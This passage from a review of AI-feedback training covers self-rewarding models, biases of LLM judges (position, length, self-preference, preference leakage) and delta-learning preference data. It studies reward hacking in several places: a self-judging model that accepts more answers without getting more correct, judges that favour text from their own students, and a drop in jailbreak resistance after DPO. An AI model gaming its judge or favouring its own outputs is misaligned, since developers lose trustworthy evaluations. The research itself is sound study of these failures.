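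The evidence that the model became a better judge is weaker than the paper's summary suggests. On 170 pairs that GPT-4 had labelled consistently, the original Llama model agreed with GPT-4 56.0% of the time and the final meta-rewarding model 57.4%. That gain of 1.4 points is smaller than the standard error for a sample of that size, which is nearly four points. In another test, each trained model picked the best and worst of seven answers that the original Llama model had written to each prompt, and GPT-4 checked the choice. Both methods finished at about 64%. Agreement with human rankings rose at first, but the rise didn't last.

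Training on judgements of judgements also made the judge more lenient. When comparing two gradings, the model preferred the one with the higher score 63% of the time in the first round and 98% in the second. When the scores were equal, it increasingly chose whichever grading came first. Its average score for a fixed set of answers rose from 4.1 to more than 4.7 out of 5, which left little room to separate good answers from better ones. The researchers trained the judging skill only in the first two rounds and used only pairs of answers in rounds three and four.

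A separate judge isn't always better. When the researchers used Starling-RM-34B, a much larger reward model, to choose the answers in the first round, the score was 24.6 instead of 27.9. They suspected that its preference for longer answers caused the lower score.

### What happened with smaller models

In *Constitution or Collapse?*, Zhang (2025) repeated the *Constitutional AI* procedure with Llama 3-8B, which is far smaller than Anthropic's model. Zhang first used supervised fine-tuning to train the model on 10,000 of its own revised answers. GPT-4o then labelled pairs of new answers, and Zhang used 5,000 pairs to train the model with DPO.

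On HEx-PHI, a set of harmful requests, the share that got a harmful answer fell from 71% to 42%. The MT-Bench score was 5.46, down from 6.05 for a version trained only to follow instructions. The score fell by a full point on the second question in each conversation and by 0.2 on the first.

Some answers also ended in a loop, repeating offers of help and wishes for a great day. Zhang traced this to repeated emojis in the model's own revisions, which the model had learned to imitate during supervised fine-tuning. This case shows the danger of training on unfiltered text from a small model more than the danger of self-judging, because GPT-4o's verdicts didn't cause the loops. Zhang concluded that self-improvement only emerges in larger models, but one run on one model can't show that. Removing the emojis and training again would have been a useful check.

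A later experiment used a model less than a tenth of that size. In *Grounding Language Models in Speech Does Not Fix "AI Flavor"*, Qian (2026) tried to make a version of Qwen3-0.6B write Chinese essays with fewer stock phrases and less repetition. The judge was a separate model, GLM-5.3-Flash. Qian called it calibrated because it first had to pass a test of 16 pairs with known answers, and it got them all right.

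The small model wrote eight answers to each of 32 prompts. The judge compared pairs of similar-length answers in both orders, and Qian kept a pair only if the two verdicts agreed. The first training run used 89 pairs and took four and a half minutes on a GPU. The judge then made 24 comparisons between the trained model and the original on prompts left out of training. The trained model won 18, lost 2 and tied 4, for a win rate of 0.83 with ties counted as half, and its measured repetition fell to zero.

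This test is very small. The 95% confidence interval runs from 0.71 to 0.94, and the 24 comparisons are not fully independent because they come from only eight prompts. The "two independent judges" were separate runs of GLM-5.3-Flash, which also labelled the training pairs. Qian tried no other judge model on these results, and it remains unconfirmed whether people would prefer the same answers.

Later runs, each starting again from the original model, were less successful. With 240 pairs, the median answer shrank to 75 characters, although the prompt asked for about 300. The judge had chosen the shorter answer in 68% of the pairs it labelled consistently, and DPO amplified that tendency. Restricting the data to pairs whose answers differed in length by at most 30 characters didn't solve the problem, because conversational answers also tend to be short.

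DPO worked better with a supervised fine-tuning term on the chosen answers added to its loss. With a weight of 0.3 on that term, the answers were longer but lost the improved style. A weight of 0.1 kept the style and restored some of the length, though the paper gives two figures for the median, 156 and 213 characters. The model trained with the 0.1 weight won 77% of its comparisons with the original model and 48% of those with the model trained on 89 pairs, so the judge detected no improvement from the additional data.

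### Why self-judging helps, and when it stops

A model that judges itself receives no new facts, but it can still improve because its answers vary in quality. If it scores its better answers higher more often than not, DPO makes answers like them more common. Yuan and colleagues concluded that their training mainly helped the model use knowledge it already had, which would explain the small gains in mathematics.

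As a model improves, further progress gets harder because fewer groups of sampled answers contain both good and bad ones. If half of a model's answers are good, 88% of groups of four contain both, but if 90% are good, only 34% do. When a group's answers are all good or all bad, the judge chooses on finer differences or on irrelevant ones such as length. Training on self-generated text can also make the answers less varied, which the survey *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models* (2026) lists among the main failures of such systems.

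In *Why Self-Rewarding Works*, Fu, Wang and colleagues (2026) analyse a simplified case mathematically. The reward for an answer is the logarithm of the probability the model already gives it, so the model writes no verdict. Suppose a model gives three answers probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. With β at 1, the best policy under the KL-penalised objective squares these probabilities and rescales them, which gives 0.66, 0.24 and 0.11. A second round gives 0.87, 0.11 and 0.02. The model becomes more consistent because it concentrates probability on the answer it was already most likely to give.

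Fu and colleagues prove that a single round can fail if the starting model spreads its probability too thinly. They measure this by averaging one divided by the probability of the favourite answer. A probability of 0.5 gives a value of 2, and a probability of 0.01 gives 100. The larger the average, the more samples a round needs. Over repeated rounds, the effect of a poor start fades exponentially, and the remaining error shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the number of samples. But these results concern confidence, so if the favourite answer is wrong, the process makes the model more certain of it.

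In *Understanding and Mitigating the Fragility of Self-Rewarding Optimization*, Zhu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) found that training a model on its own written verdicts can make it worse if it starts out as a poor judge. They ran three rounds of self-rewarding on safety questions and used GPT-5 to score the answers. Qwen2.5-7B's score rose from 86.6% to 88.8%, 89.8% and then 90.1%, with smaller gains each round. Llama-3.2-3B's score fell from 88.6% to 45.4%. Its initial verdicts agreed with those of GPT-5 in 71.8% of cases, compared with 84.8% for Llama-3.1-8B, whose score improved.

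To test whether judging accuracy was the cause, the researchers changed some of Llama-3.1-8B's verdicts. With the verdicts unchanged, the model's score rose by 2.3 points over three rounds. When they flipped enough correct verdicts to lower the initial agreement to 80.6%, the score rose by 0.3 points, and when they lowered the agreement to 72.1%, it fell by 13.3 points. When they corrected some wrong verdicts instead, the score rose by as much as 5.7 points.

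They also separated the harm done by wrong labels from the harm done by a judge that changes with the policy. In the run that started at 72.1%, the score fell by another 12.8 points after the first update. When the original model was kept as a fixed judge, the score fell by only 0.1 points. The policy and the judge share parameters, so training on bad verdicts also damages the next round's judge. With part of each update that would alter the model's verdicts blocked, Llama-3.2-3B ended at 84.4% instead of 45.4%, though 84.4% was still below its starting score.

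These percentages do not give a general threshold. GPT-5 approved about 90% of Llama-3.1-8B's initial answers, so a judge that approved every answer would have agreed with GPT-5 about 90% of the time. That is more often than the model did, but such a judge would have provided no pairs to train on. Zhu and colleagues found that the turning point varied with the model and task, and that the choice of training prompts could make a stable run decline.

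A self-judge also tends to be weakest where the policy most needs correction. In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (2026), a model chose between answers written with and without user feedback. It correctly preferred the version with feedback 87.7% of the time when it could have repaired the original answer alone, and 72.2% when it needed the feedback. *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (Zhou, 2026) reports an extreme case. Qwen3 models trained on their own verdicts about school mathematics, with their reasoning suppressed. The share of answers the judge accepted rose from 72% to 94%, while the share that were correct stayed at 20%.

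Some outside feedback may be enough to avoid this. *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback* (2026) trains Claude Haiku 4.5 to write alignment research plans, uses the same model as the judge, and gives the judge written feedback from the stronger Claude Opus 4.5. The experiment measures how far a limited amount of this feedback can close the gap between training on Haiku's scores and training on Opus's.

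## How a judge's biases enter the training data

Between 2023 and 2025, researchers documented systematic errors in LLM judges, such as favouring the first answer, the longer answer or text that resembles their own. How much an error harms training depends partly on how often it occurs, but more on whether it follows a pattern the policy can learn.

### Random and systematic errors

Suppose a judge compares pairs of equally good answers, one longer than the other. If it picks at random, it might choose the longer answer in 55 of the first 100 pairs, but over 10,000 pairs the share will very probably lie between 49% and 51%, so the policy learns almost nothing about length. If the judge instead has a 60% chance of picking the longer answer in each pair, the share will settle near 60% as more pairs are collected.

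When a judge makes random errors, training still pushes the policy in the right direction, but less strongly. Suppose a judge picks the better answer 90% of the time, and a fifth of its verdicts are then flipped at random. The better answer wins 74% of the time, and under the Bradley-Terry formula, the reward difference that fits the verdicts falls from 2.2 to about 1.0.

DPO can turn a mild systematic preference into a very strong one. A 60% preference corresponds to odds of 1.5 to one and a reward difference of about 0.41. With β at 0.1, the best policy under the KL-penalised objective multiplies the reference model's odds of the longer answer by:

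e^(0.405/0.1) = 1.5^10 ≈ 58

If the reference model gave the two answers equal probability, the optimal policy would choose the longer one 98% of the time. A 55% preference for the longer answer would multiply its odds by 7, and a 52% preference would double them.

This calculation assumes that the answers differ only in length and that the Bradley-Terry formula describes the judge's choices. It also assumes that there are enough similar pairs for the loss to reflect the 60–40 split, that the policy is flexible enough to represent the optimum, and that training continues until the policy reaches it.

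The factor of 58 is best read as a limit, because real training usually stops well before that point. In *Olmo 3* (2025), the Allen Institute's researchers found that scores on AlpacaEval and a test of logic puzzles stopped improving or fell after about 75,000 to 100,000 pairs, so they tuned the amount of data. The policy also uses the same parameters for every prompt, and pairs in which a short answer is clearly better counteract the preference for length.

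Most pairs also differ in quality, and bias does the most damage when that difference is small. If a judge would pick the better of two equally long answers 70% of the time, the same length preference raises that to 78% when the better answer is longer and lowers it to 61% when it is shorter, so the judge still usually picks the better answer. But if the judge would pick the better answer only 55% of the time, the length preference lowers this to 45% when that answer is shorter, and the judge then picks the worse one more often.

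### Position

To measure position bias, researchers show a judge each pair of answers in both orders. They count how often the verdict changes, or how far the first-listed answer's share of wins is from 50%. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, tested 21 judges in March and April 2026. On MT-Bench, the first-listed answer's share of wins differed from 50% by 0.2 percentage points for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 0.4 for Claude Opus 4.6, 8.3 for GPT-5.4 and 19.2 for Qwen 3 8B. With Qwen as the judge, one of the two positions won 69% of the time. The three switched off built-in reasoning in the models that have it, which may have affected the results.

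Repeating the same comparison would not have exposed the problem. Qwen 3 8B's verdicts were almost identical when the same pairs were repeated. Its reliability, 0.992 out of 1, was the highest Norman and colleagues measured.

Position matters more when the choice is difficult. The median judge changed its verdict in 9% of pairs on MT-Bench and 17% on the harder JudgeBench. For GPT-4o-mini the figure rose from 13% to 38%, but Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro changed their verdicts less often on JudgeBench. The survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) likewise reports that position bias is strongest when two answers are close in quality.

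Even the direction of a judge's position bias can vary between tasks. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), GPT-4o-mini favoured the first answer on 21 of 29 questions. But in *BayesJudge* (2026), where it compared machine-written summaries in both orders, it mostly favoured the second. Among the 329 pairs where the order affected its verdict, it chose whichever summary came second in 273 and whichever came first in 27. Claude Haiku 4.5, which had a bias of only 4.1 points on MT-Bench, chose whichever came second in 794 of 908 such pairs. Developers therefore can't assume that a judge's position bias on one task will be the same on another.

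A policy can't learn position bias directly, because it writes one answer at a time and so has no order to favour. If the developer lists the answers in random order, the bias becomes random error in the labels. Suppose a judge automatically picks the first answer in 30% of pairs and judges 80% of the others correctly. The automatic picks are right half the time, so the judge's overall accuracy is 71%.

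A judge's bias toward answers in a particular position becomes systematic if the order of the answers follows a pattern. Suppose a developer always lists a draft first and its revision second, and the judge picks the second answer regardless of quality in 30% of pairs. Even if the revisions are no better on average, they will win 65% of the time. The policy will then learn whatever the revisions have in common, such as extra caveats.

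Judging each pair a second time with the answers swapped removes the effect of answer order. Lee and colleagues averaged the two results, while *Retrieval Augmented Generation Compositionality* (2026) counts a win only if both orders agree. Discarding pairs where the orders disagree removes many of the close comparisons, and it does not correct preferences unrelated to order. Qian's judge, for example, still favoured shorter answers after swapping.

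### Length and style

Length bias seems to have become much smaller in at least one kind of test. Norman and colleagues used MT-Bench to measure the correlation between the difference in answer length and the judge's verdict. It was below 0.011 for all 21 judges, where 0 would mean no relationship.

The researchers caution that they used only one judging prompt. A raw correlation also can't separate the effect of length from that of quality. If the better answers in a test tend to be longer, an unbiased judge should show a positive correlation, so a value near zero could mean the judge prefers short answers. A cleaner test would compare answers of equal quality, or pad an answer and see whether the verdict changes.

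Chosen and rejected answers in training data can still differ greatly in length. In a fifth of the GPT-judged pairs in *Olmo 3*, the chosen answer was at least 538 tokens longer than the rejected one. The researchers had switched the judge in this pipeline to GPT-4.1, whose correlation in the MT-Bench test was only 0.003. They attribute the gap partly to judges' preference for longer answers, but they had also deliberately included answers from weaker models and used the worst answer to each prompt as the rejected one.

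Chosen answers can be longer than rejected ones even when no judge picks them. *Olmo 3* describes a second set of pairs, built with delta learning, in which every chosen answer came from Qwen3 32B and every rejected one from the much smaller Qwen3 0.6B. In a fifth of these pairs, the chosen answer was at least 564 tokens longer, because larger models tended to write more.

*The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2025) gives better evidence that a judge's labels can lengthen a policy's answers. The researchers labelled the same answers in two ways, by the size of the model that wrote them and by GPT-4o's verdicts. The policy trained on GPT-4o's labels wrote about 200 characters more per answer than the one trained on the model-size labels. The researchers think length bias in the judge is the likely cause. Since labelling by model size can itself favour long answers, this difference may understate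 the total effect of length in the data.

The DPO loss is itself sensitive to length because it sums log-probabilities over tokens. Making every token 1% more likely adds about 3 to the log-ratio of a 300-token answer, but only about 1 for a 100-token answer. *Length Desensitization in Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) compared the usual calculation with one that counts the same number of tokens in both answers. The average gap in log-probability between the two answers changed by 14 to 20 for two Llama models. DPO subtracts the reference model's gap, so these figures don't show how much extra length a policy will learn.

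As a remedy, the OLMo 3 team filtered the general chat and multi-turn data so that the two answers in each pair differed by no more than 100 tokens. The team tried several limits and chose the final model by comparing benchmark scores with answer length and reading its answers. The filter made answers substantially shorter but lowered scores on mathematics tests where longer working helps. In informal tests, the team almost always preferred the shorter answers.

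The filtered model also did better after reinforcement learning. For models with seven billion parameters, this stage limited each answer to about 8,000 tokens, and the researchers suspect a more concise model could use that space better. Training was also steadier than when they started from an unfiltered model with higher scores.

A length filter limits the difference in length between the two answers, but the remaining data may still favour longer ones. If the judge picks the longer answer in 60% of pairs that differ by 80 tokens, all those pairs pass the filter and the skew remains. A developer could also balance the data so that the chosen answer is the longer one in half the pairs. But length can be tied to other features, such as the conversational style in Qian's data.

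Style is harder to measure because it can't easily be counted. Researchers can change an answer's formatting or phrasing, try to keep the content the same, and check whether the judge's verdict changes. The language a text is written in can also affect its score. *Fairness or Fluency?* cites several studies in which judges gave lower scores to text in languages with little training data.

### Self-preference

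A judge may favour text it wrote. Researchers can measure this by comparing its verdicts on its own answers with those of people or an unrelated judge. *Preference Leakage* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2025) compares two public leaderboards: AlpacaEval 2.0, where a preview version of GPT-4 was the judge, and LMArena, where people vote. GPT-4 ranked itself one place higher than people did. This result covers only one model on an older leaderboard, so it is weak evidence of the size of the bias in current judges.

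A judge may favour its own answers without recognising them as its own. Research cited in *Fairness or Fluency?* suggests that judges favour text with low perplexity, meaning text they can easily predict. A model's own answers usually have low perplexity for that model, and answers from another model that writes similarly can too.

Self-preference could have affected UltraFeedback because GPT-4 rated its own answers alongside those of weaker models. Swapping the order of the answers can't correct this. *Retrieval Augmented Generation Compositionality* tries to avoid the problem by having GPT-5.1 compare only answers that it wrote itself. The judge then can't favour its own answers over another model's, but it could still favour whichever answer is more typical of its writing.

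As a further check, Claude Sonnet 4.5 judged answers to 50 of the questions. The two judges agreed moderately, though their absolute scores differed. A second judge from another company can expose some of the first judge's preferences, but not those they share.

### Preference leakage

Self-preference can also lead a judge to favour a model trained on data the judge wrote, by rewarding habits the model learned from that data. Li and colleagues call this preference leakage. They distinguish three relationships between the judge and the model that writes the data. The two can be the same model, one can be fine-tuned from the other or trained on its outputs, or both can belong to the same model family.

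In the main experiment, three teacher models (GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B) each answered the same 30,000 prompts from UltraFeedback. The researchers then created student models by fine-tuning separate copies of Mistral-7B and Qwen-2.5-14B on each teacher's answers. They started from versions that had only been pretrained, so that instruction data from other models wouldn't distort the results. For each pair of students, their two teachers compared the students' answers to the questions in Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval 2.0.

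The preference leakage score measures how much a student's win rate depends on who judges it. Suppose a student wins 60% of comparisons when its own teacher judges and 40% when the other teacher does. The average is 50%, and the win rate under its own teacher is 20% higher than that average. The score is the mean of this relative difference across the two students.

| Teachers acting as judges | Mistral-7B students | Qwen-2.5-14B students |
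|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Flash | 23.6% | 27.9% |
| GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B | −0.1% | 1.7% |
| Llama 3.3 70B and Gemini 1.5 Flash | 16.4% | 21.9% |

These results show a strong effect, but only in pairs that include Gemini. Li and colleagues describe leakage as widespread, but three teachers are limited evidence for that claim. Still, a score near zero doesn't prove that two judges are fair. If GPT-4o and Llama have similar preferences, each may favour both students' habits equally, and the score would not reflect that bias.

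The researchers then varied the relationship, using Mistral students and the GPT-4o and Gemini data. To test inheritance, they had a first student write the training data for a second, which the original teachers judged.

| Relationship between data writer and judge | Score |
|---|---|
| Same model | 23.6% |
| Inheritance, with the same prompts | 19.3% |
| Inheritance, with different prompts | 22.3% |
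| Same family, closely related versions | 8.9% |
| Same family, older versions | 2.8% |

The preference remained almost intact after a second generation of training. Leakage also increased with the share of the training data that came from the teacher, with no clear safe threshold. It was greatest in the smallest students.

Training on the teachers' preferences caused much less leakage than training on their answers. The researchers fine-tuned a model on human-written answers, had the teachers compare two answers to each prompt, and then trained the model on these preferences with DPO. The leakage score was 5.2%, compared with 23.6% for supervised fine-tuning on the teachers' answers, probably because the DPO student never had to imitate the teacher's writing. It could still learn the teacher's tastes, and the experiment used only one pair of teachers, so the result doesn't rule out larger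 effects elsewhere.

The judges couldn't reliably identify their students' answers, but the answers did contain recognisable habits. A small classifier trained for the task could tell which of three students had written an answer 82.4% of the time, compared with about a third for guessing. When another model rewrote the answers to remove their style, the score for the GPT-4o and Gemini students fell from 17.5% to 9.0%. Removing formatting reduced it to 9.8%, and changing the wording reduced it to 11.2%. The rewriting model may have added habits of its own, so these figures don't cleanly separate the effects of style, formatting and wording.

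Leakage can raise a model's place on a leaderboard even when the model is no better than its rivals. Suppose two student models are equally good, but each teacher, acting as judge, gives its own student 62% of the wins, which corresponds to a leakage score of about 24%. A developer who trains a student on GPT-4o's answers and uses GPT-4o as the judge will see a clear lead, but the same student will lose 62% of the time if the other teacher is the judge.

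The evidence from real leaderboards is much weaker. Li and colleagues found that three Vicuna models, which they count as students of GPT-4, ranked an average of 1.33 places higher on AlpacaEval 2.0 than on LMArena. But the leaderboards differ in more than their judges, and three related models are a small sample. The concern still applies to Zephyr, because GPT-4 produced both its preference labels and its chat scores, but we can't tell from these experiments how much of Zephyr's improvement was due to leakage.

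Human labels provide a more direct check. On pairs that people had already labelled, GPT-4's rate of errors in favour of its related students was 17.8 points higher than its rate of errors against them. Prompting the judge to avoid the bias didn't help, and neither did paraphrasing the answers. Having it reason step by step reduced the difference to 15.6 points. Adjusting its scores with a separate set of examples reduced the difference to 7.3 points, but this requires examples suited to the judge and task.

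### Training a less biased judge

Developers can also try to remove the bias by training the judge. In *FairJudge*, Yang, Feng and colleagues (2026) built a set of about 16,000 judging examples and used it to train versions of Qwen3-VL with two, four and eight billion parameters. They first used supervised fine-tuning to teach the models to follow a rubric, explain their reasoning and give a verdict.

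In the second stage, each preference pair contained two judgements instead of two answers. The researchers changed features such as the order, length or format of the answers being judged without changing their meaning. A judgement that followed the rubric despite the change became the chosen example, and one that showed a bias became the rejected example. They then used DPO to train the judge to favour the chosen judgements. These came from a stronger judge, so any bias it failed to avoid could also enter the data.

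The last stage used GRPO to make the judge more consistent across formats. A judge that scores one answer 8 and another 6 should also choose the first in a direct comparison. The reward was 2 when the pairwise verdict matched the order of the reference scores and 0 when it didn't.

On PandaLM, a test with human labels, the eight-billion-parameter judge agreed with people 76.8% of the time, compared with 69.6% for the original model. Without the DPO stage, which was meant to remove bias, agreement was 75.7%, so that stage accounted for only about one point of the 7.2-point gain. The judge's separate scores and pairwise verdicts were consistent in 65.5% of cases, up from 60.6%.

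These results are stronger evidence that the judge is more accurate than that it is less biased. Yang and colleagues report agreement, speed and consistency between formats, but not how often a verdict changes when the answers swap places or one gets longer. They suggest that the judge's more stable verdicts would suit preference training and reinforcement learning, but they tested it only on judging benchmarks and didn't train a policy with its verdicts.

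## What small open models learn from AI preference data

A small model trained on AI preference data could be learning from the judge's verdicts, or from answers that stronger models wrote. Zephyr's gains could have come from either. Since 2024, researchers have tried to separate the two by changing the judge, the answers or the training method.

### A stronger judge or a stronger teacher

In *A Critical Evaluation of AI Feedback for Aligning Large Language Models*, Sharma, Keh and colleagues (2024) noticed that popular open recipes used answers from GPT-3.5 in the supervised stage but verdicts from the much stronger GPT-4 in the preference stage. They asked what would happen if GPT-4 wrote the supervised answers as well.

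The study used about 46,000 single-turn prompts from ShareGPT, a collection of conversations shared by users, to train several base models in three ways. One version learned from GPT-3.5's answers to all the prompts, and a second from GPT-4's. A third learned from GPT-3.5's answers to 10% of the prompts and then went through DPO on the other 90%, with GPT-4 as the judge. Using only 10% of the prompts for supervised training did the third version little harm, because Llama 7B had done almost as well with 10% of the supervised data as with all of it.

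The researchers chose conditions that favoured preference training. Each pair combined an answer from the supervised teacher with one from the model in training, which worked better than pairing two of the model's own answers. GPT-4 used the same prompt to label the pairs and to grade the final models on AlpacaEval.

Preference training beat supervised training on GPT-3.5's answers, by more than 10 points for some models, but supervised training on GPT-4's answers matched or beat preference training for every base model. When GPT-4 both wrote the supervised answers and judged the pairs, the preference stage added almost nothing. The same was true when Claude filled both roles. The verdicts may have carried little information in this setting, since a judge comparing GPT-4's answer with a small model's will usually pick GPT-4's.

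Correct verdicts can also help less when a student rarely produces good answers to compare. Sharma and colleagues simulated this with 100 possible answers ranked from worst to best. The teacher's answers centred on the 80th percentile and the student's on the 40th. One student imitated 500,000 of the teacher's answers, while another learned from 500,000 correctly labelled pairs of its own answers. The second student improved but stayed well behind the first, because hardly any of the answers in its pairs were as good as the teacher's.

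The base model affected the win rate more than the source of the answers in the pairs. Mistral 7B won 71.1% of its AlpacaEval comparisons after training on pairs built with its own answers, and 68.5% after training on pairs built with Llama 7B's. Llama 7B won 45.0% with its own pairs and 47.6% with Mistral's. Swapping the pairs changed each model's win rate by 2.6 points, which is small relative to the standard errors of about 1.7 points.

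Sharma and colleagues warn against applying their result to human feedback, because answers written by people may not be good enough to imitate. Comparing two answers can take a language model more compute than writing one, because it has to read both.

### Pairs from two weak models

The Allen Institute for AI kept the judge but used stronger answers for Tülu 3 in late 2024. It collected answers to 271,000 prompts from models that included Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen 2.5 72B. Scoring them with GPT-4o cost roughly $10,000. For each prompt, the highest-scoring answer became the chosen one and a lower-scoring answer became the rejected one.

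*The Delta Learning Hypothesis* kept Tülu 3's prompts and its eight-billion-parameter starting model, but removed every strong model from the preference stage. Qwen 2.5 3B wrote all the chosen answers and Qwen 2.5 1.5B wrote all the rejected ones, with no judge involved. GPT-4o later rated a sample of the new chosen answers at 3.98 out of 5 on average, compared with 4.44 for those in Tülu 3's data.

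The two datasets gave almost the same results:

| Benchmark | Before DPO | Tülu 3's judged pairs | Qwen 2.5 3B over 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2 (chat) | 12.2 | 32.8 | 36.1 |
| IFEval (explicit instructions) | 71.3 | 80.4 | 78.6 |
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 31.2 | 42.6 | 42.6 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 76.0 | 84.2 | 83.4 |
| BIG-Bench Hard (reasoning) | 69.2 | 69.2 | 69.4 |
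| MMLU (knowledge) | 66.1 | 69.8 | 69.4 |
| HumanEval (coding) | 86.2 | 84.7 | 84.4 |
| TruthfulQA | 46.8 | 56.1 | 57.7 |
| Average of all 11 benchmarks | 57.2 | 63.0 | 63.4 |

Chat accounted for more than a third of the weak pairs' total gain. Mathematics also improved a lot, but general reasoning and coding hardly changed.

The student can't have got these gains by copying Qwen 2.5 3B, which averaged only 57.5. The evidence is clearer with two Llama models. On GSM8K, the student scored 76.0, Llama 3.2 3B scored 75.7 and Llama 3.2 1B scored 44.4. Training the student to prefer the 3B model's answers over the 1B model's raised its score to 81.5.

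### Why contrast matters more than quality

A toy experiment in the same paper shows how this can happen. Llama 3.2 3B normally averages 5.9 bold headings per answer. Supervised fine-tuning on answers with three headings reduced that to 4.4. DPO on pairs in which an answer with three headings was preferred to one with two raised it to 81.1, and the model turned nearly every word into a heading. Reversing the preference lowered the average to 1.1, while training on pairs in which both answers had three headings gave 6.1. The model learned to write more headings, and nothing in the DPO loss stopped the increase at three.

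The same can happen with answer quality, though the effect is much smaller. The researchers filtered UltraFeedback to keep only answers from models weaker than Llama 3. Llama 3.1 8B initially averaged 63.9 on eight benchmarks. Supervised fine-tuning on the chosen answers lowered that average to 56.1, while DPO on the pairs raised it to 64.5.

They also proved a version of the claim for logistic regression, a simple classifier in which each model is a vector and its accuracy depends on its angle to the correct vector. Suppose the cosine of that angle is 0.8 for the student, 0.5 for the better teacher and 0.3 for the worse one. The student is then right about 80% of the time and the teachers 67% and 60%, so imitating either would make the student worse. Preference training instead moves the student along the difference between the teachers, which points the right way by 0.5 − 0.3 = 0.2. Provided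 that training stops in time, the student improves if:

(α_c − α_r) × (1 − α_0²) > α_0 × overlap

The cosines of the chosen teacher, the rejected teacher and the student are α_c, α_r and α_0. The overlap measures how closely the difference between the teachers' errors lines up with the student's errors. Here the left side is 0.2 × 0.36 = 0.072, so the overlap has to be below 0.09. In a space with many dimensions, unrelated errors are nearly perpendicular, so the overlap is close to zero. But language models' errors may be related, because the models learn from much of the same text.

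To find out how much better the chosen answers need to be than the rejected ones, the researchers trained students on all 21 pairings of seven Qwen 2.5 models. The gains grew as the gap between GPT-4o's ratings of the paired models widened to about 0.55 points on the five-point scale, then levelled off. Once the chosen answers were about as good as the student's own, improving them further made little difference.

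Training the student to prefer the 72B model's answers over those of the 32B or 14B model made it worse, even though these two pairings contained some of the best answers. When both answers show clear and correct working, DPO makes that working more likely in one and less likely in the other. These effects largely cancel, and the student may be left learning from a minor difference in phrasing. Both answers also became less likely during training in these two runs, and the researchers suspect that the student was learning to avoid good answers.

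The OLMo 3 team had a similar problem with its judged pairs. Improving both the chosen and rejected answers brought no gain until the team restored the contrast between them with answers from weaker models. The final mix for the seven-billion-parameter model had 125,000 judged pairs built from the answers of 23 open models, 125,000 delta pairs (a Qwen3 32B answer preferred over a Qwen3 0.6B answer), and 10,000 multi-turn conversations.

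In the Qwen 2.5 experiments, DPO on the 3B model's answers helped more than supervised fine-tuning on the 72B model's answers. This seems to conflict with the results of Sharma and colleagues, but they started from base models. The Tülu student had already been trained on human-written and GPT-4o answers, so it probably had less left to learn from further imitation.

### When two models write all the answers

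Making preference data with two small models and no judge may not work reliably, though it would suit developers with little money. In *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis*, Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues (2026) took the judged preference data for OLMo 2 1B and kept the prompts, but used Qwen3 4B's answers as the chosen ones and Qwen3 0.6B's as the rejected ones. They trained six small models on each version of the data. The table shows the average change in points on seven benchmarks.

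| Student | Judged answers from many models | Qwen3 4B over 0.6B |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2 1.5B | +3.18 | +0.15 |
| Gemma 2 2B | +3.83 | +1.64 |
| Qwen1.5 4B | +2.64 | −1.02 |
| Qwen1.5 7B | +1.14 | −2.99 |
| Mistral 7B | +0.52 | −0.71 |
| Aya 23 8B | +1.77 | +0.76 |

Every student model scored higher with the judged data than with data from a pair of models, and about half of the average difference came from IFEval. The researchers then tried four other pairs on four of the students. For each of these students, the average score over all five pairs was lower than the score with the judged data, although two of the pairs matched or slightly beat the judged data for Mistral 7B. OLMo 2 1B gained 4.80 points on four benchmarks from the judged data and lost an average of 0.14 from the pairs.

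Their explanation is that a fixed pair of models makes the label too easy to guess. Suppose the larger model uses bullet points in 70% of its answers and the smaller one in 20%. Someone who always picks the answer with bullet points, and guesses if both or neither have them, will be right this often:

½ + ½ × |0.7 − 0.2| = 75%

Collecting more pairs from the same two models doesn't change that figure. The overall average can also hide the habit. If the larger model uses more bullet points for mathematics and fewer for code, the differences may cancel out across the dataset, but a student can still exploit each one separately. If many models write the answers and each model's answers appear on both sides, habits unrelated to quality tend to average out.

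Length was an obvious clue to the chosen answer in the Qwen3 data. The chosen answer was the longer one in 82% of answer pairs, with a median difference of 510 characters, compared with 55% and 64 characters in the judged data. Data from two OLMo 2 model pairs had almost no length difference but also did poorly, so the researchers built a classifier that used only 11 formatting features of answers to school mathematics questions. On a scale where 50% is chance and 100% is perfect separation, it scored 83% and 100% on two datasets, one of them from an OLMo 2 pair.

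During training, students ranked the single-pair data correctly about 27 percentage points more often than the judged data, but training on the single-pair data led to worse benchmark results. This fits the explanation that formatting differences caused the poor results, but Curci and colleagues haven't shown this because they didn't remove those differences and train again.

Weak pairs matched judged data in one paper but fell well short in the other, and differences between the experiments may explain why. The two papers used different students, answer models and benchmarks. Curci and colleagues had no open-ended chat test, which is where weak pairs had helped most. Most of their students were finished chat models, while the earlier experiments started from models that had only gone through supervised fine-tuning. That can't be the whole explanation, because one of their students, OLMo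 2 1B, had also gone through only that stage. Training on the single-pair data was also very sensitive to the learning rate, and a rate that suited the judged data often damaged the student. Curci and colleagues tried lower rates to make the comparison fairer, but a developer with a budget for one run might not.

### Safety and truthfulness

Preference training for general quality does little to protect a model against misuse. Tülu 3's starting model resisted jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's refusals) an average of 90.1% of the time across three tests. That fell to 79.1% after DPO on the judged pairs and 74.7% after DPO on the Qwen 2.5 3B and 1.5B pairs. The average score on tests of refusing harmful requests stayed at about 96%, so someone who ran only those tests would have missed the drop.

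The researchers explain the larger drop by noting that Qwen 2.5 3B resisted jailbreaks less often than the 1.5B model (57.6% against 71.1%), so training the student to prefer its answers may have made the student less resistant too. This doesn't explain the Llama result, because Llama 3.2 3B resisted more often than Llama 3.2 1B, yet the student trained to prefer its answers still dropped to 82.0%. The researchers also suspect that the prompts, which all these datasets shared, may not have exposed useful differences in safety. Zhang's Llama 3-8B became less harmful after training on its own revisions and preference pairs, but that training was aimed at harmlessness.

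TruthfulQA scores rose by about 10 points with both datasets, but a model that can answer correctly may still change its answer when a user objects.

### Giving up correct answers under pressure

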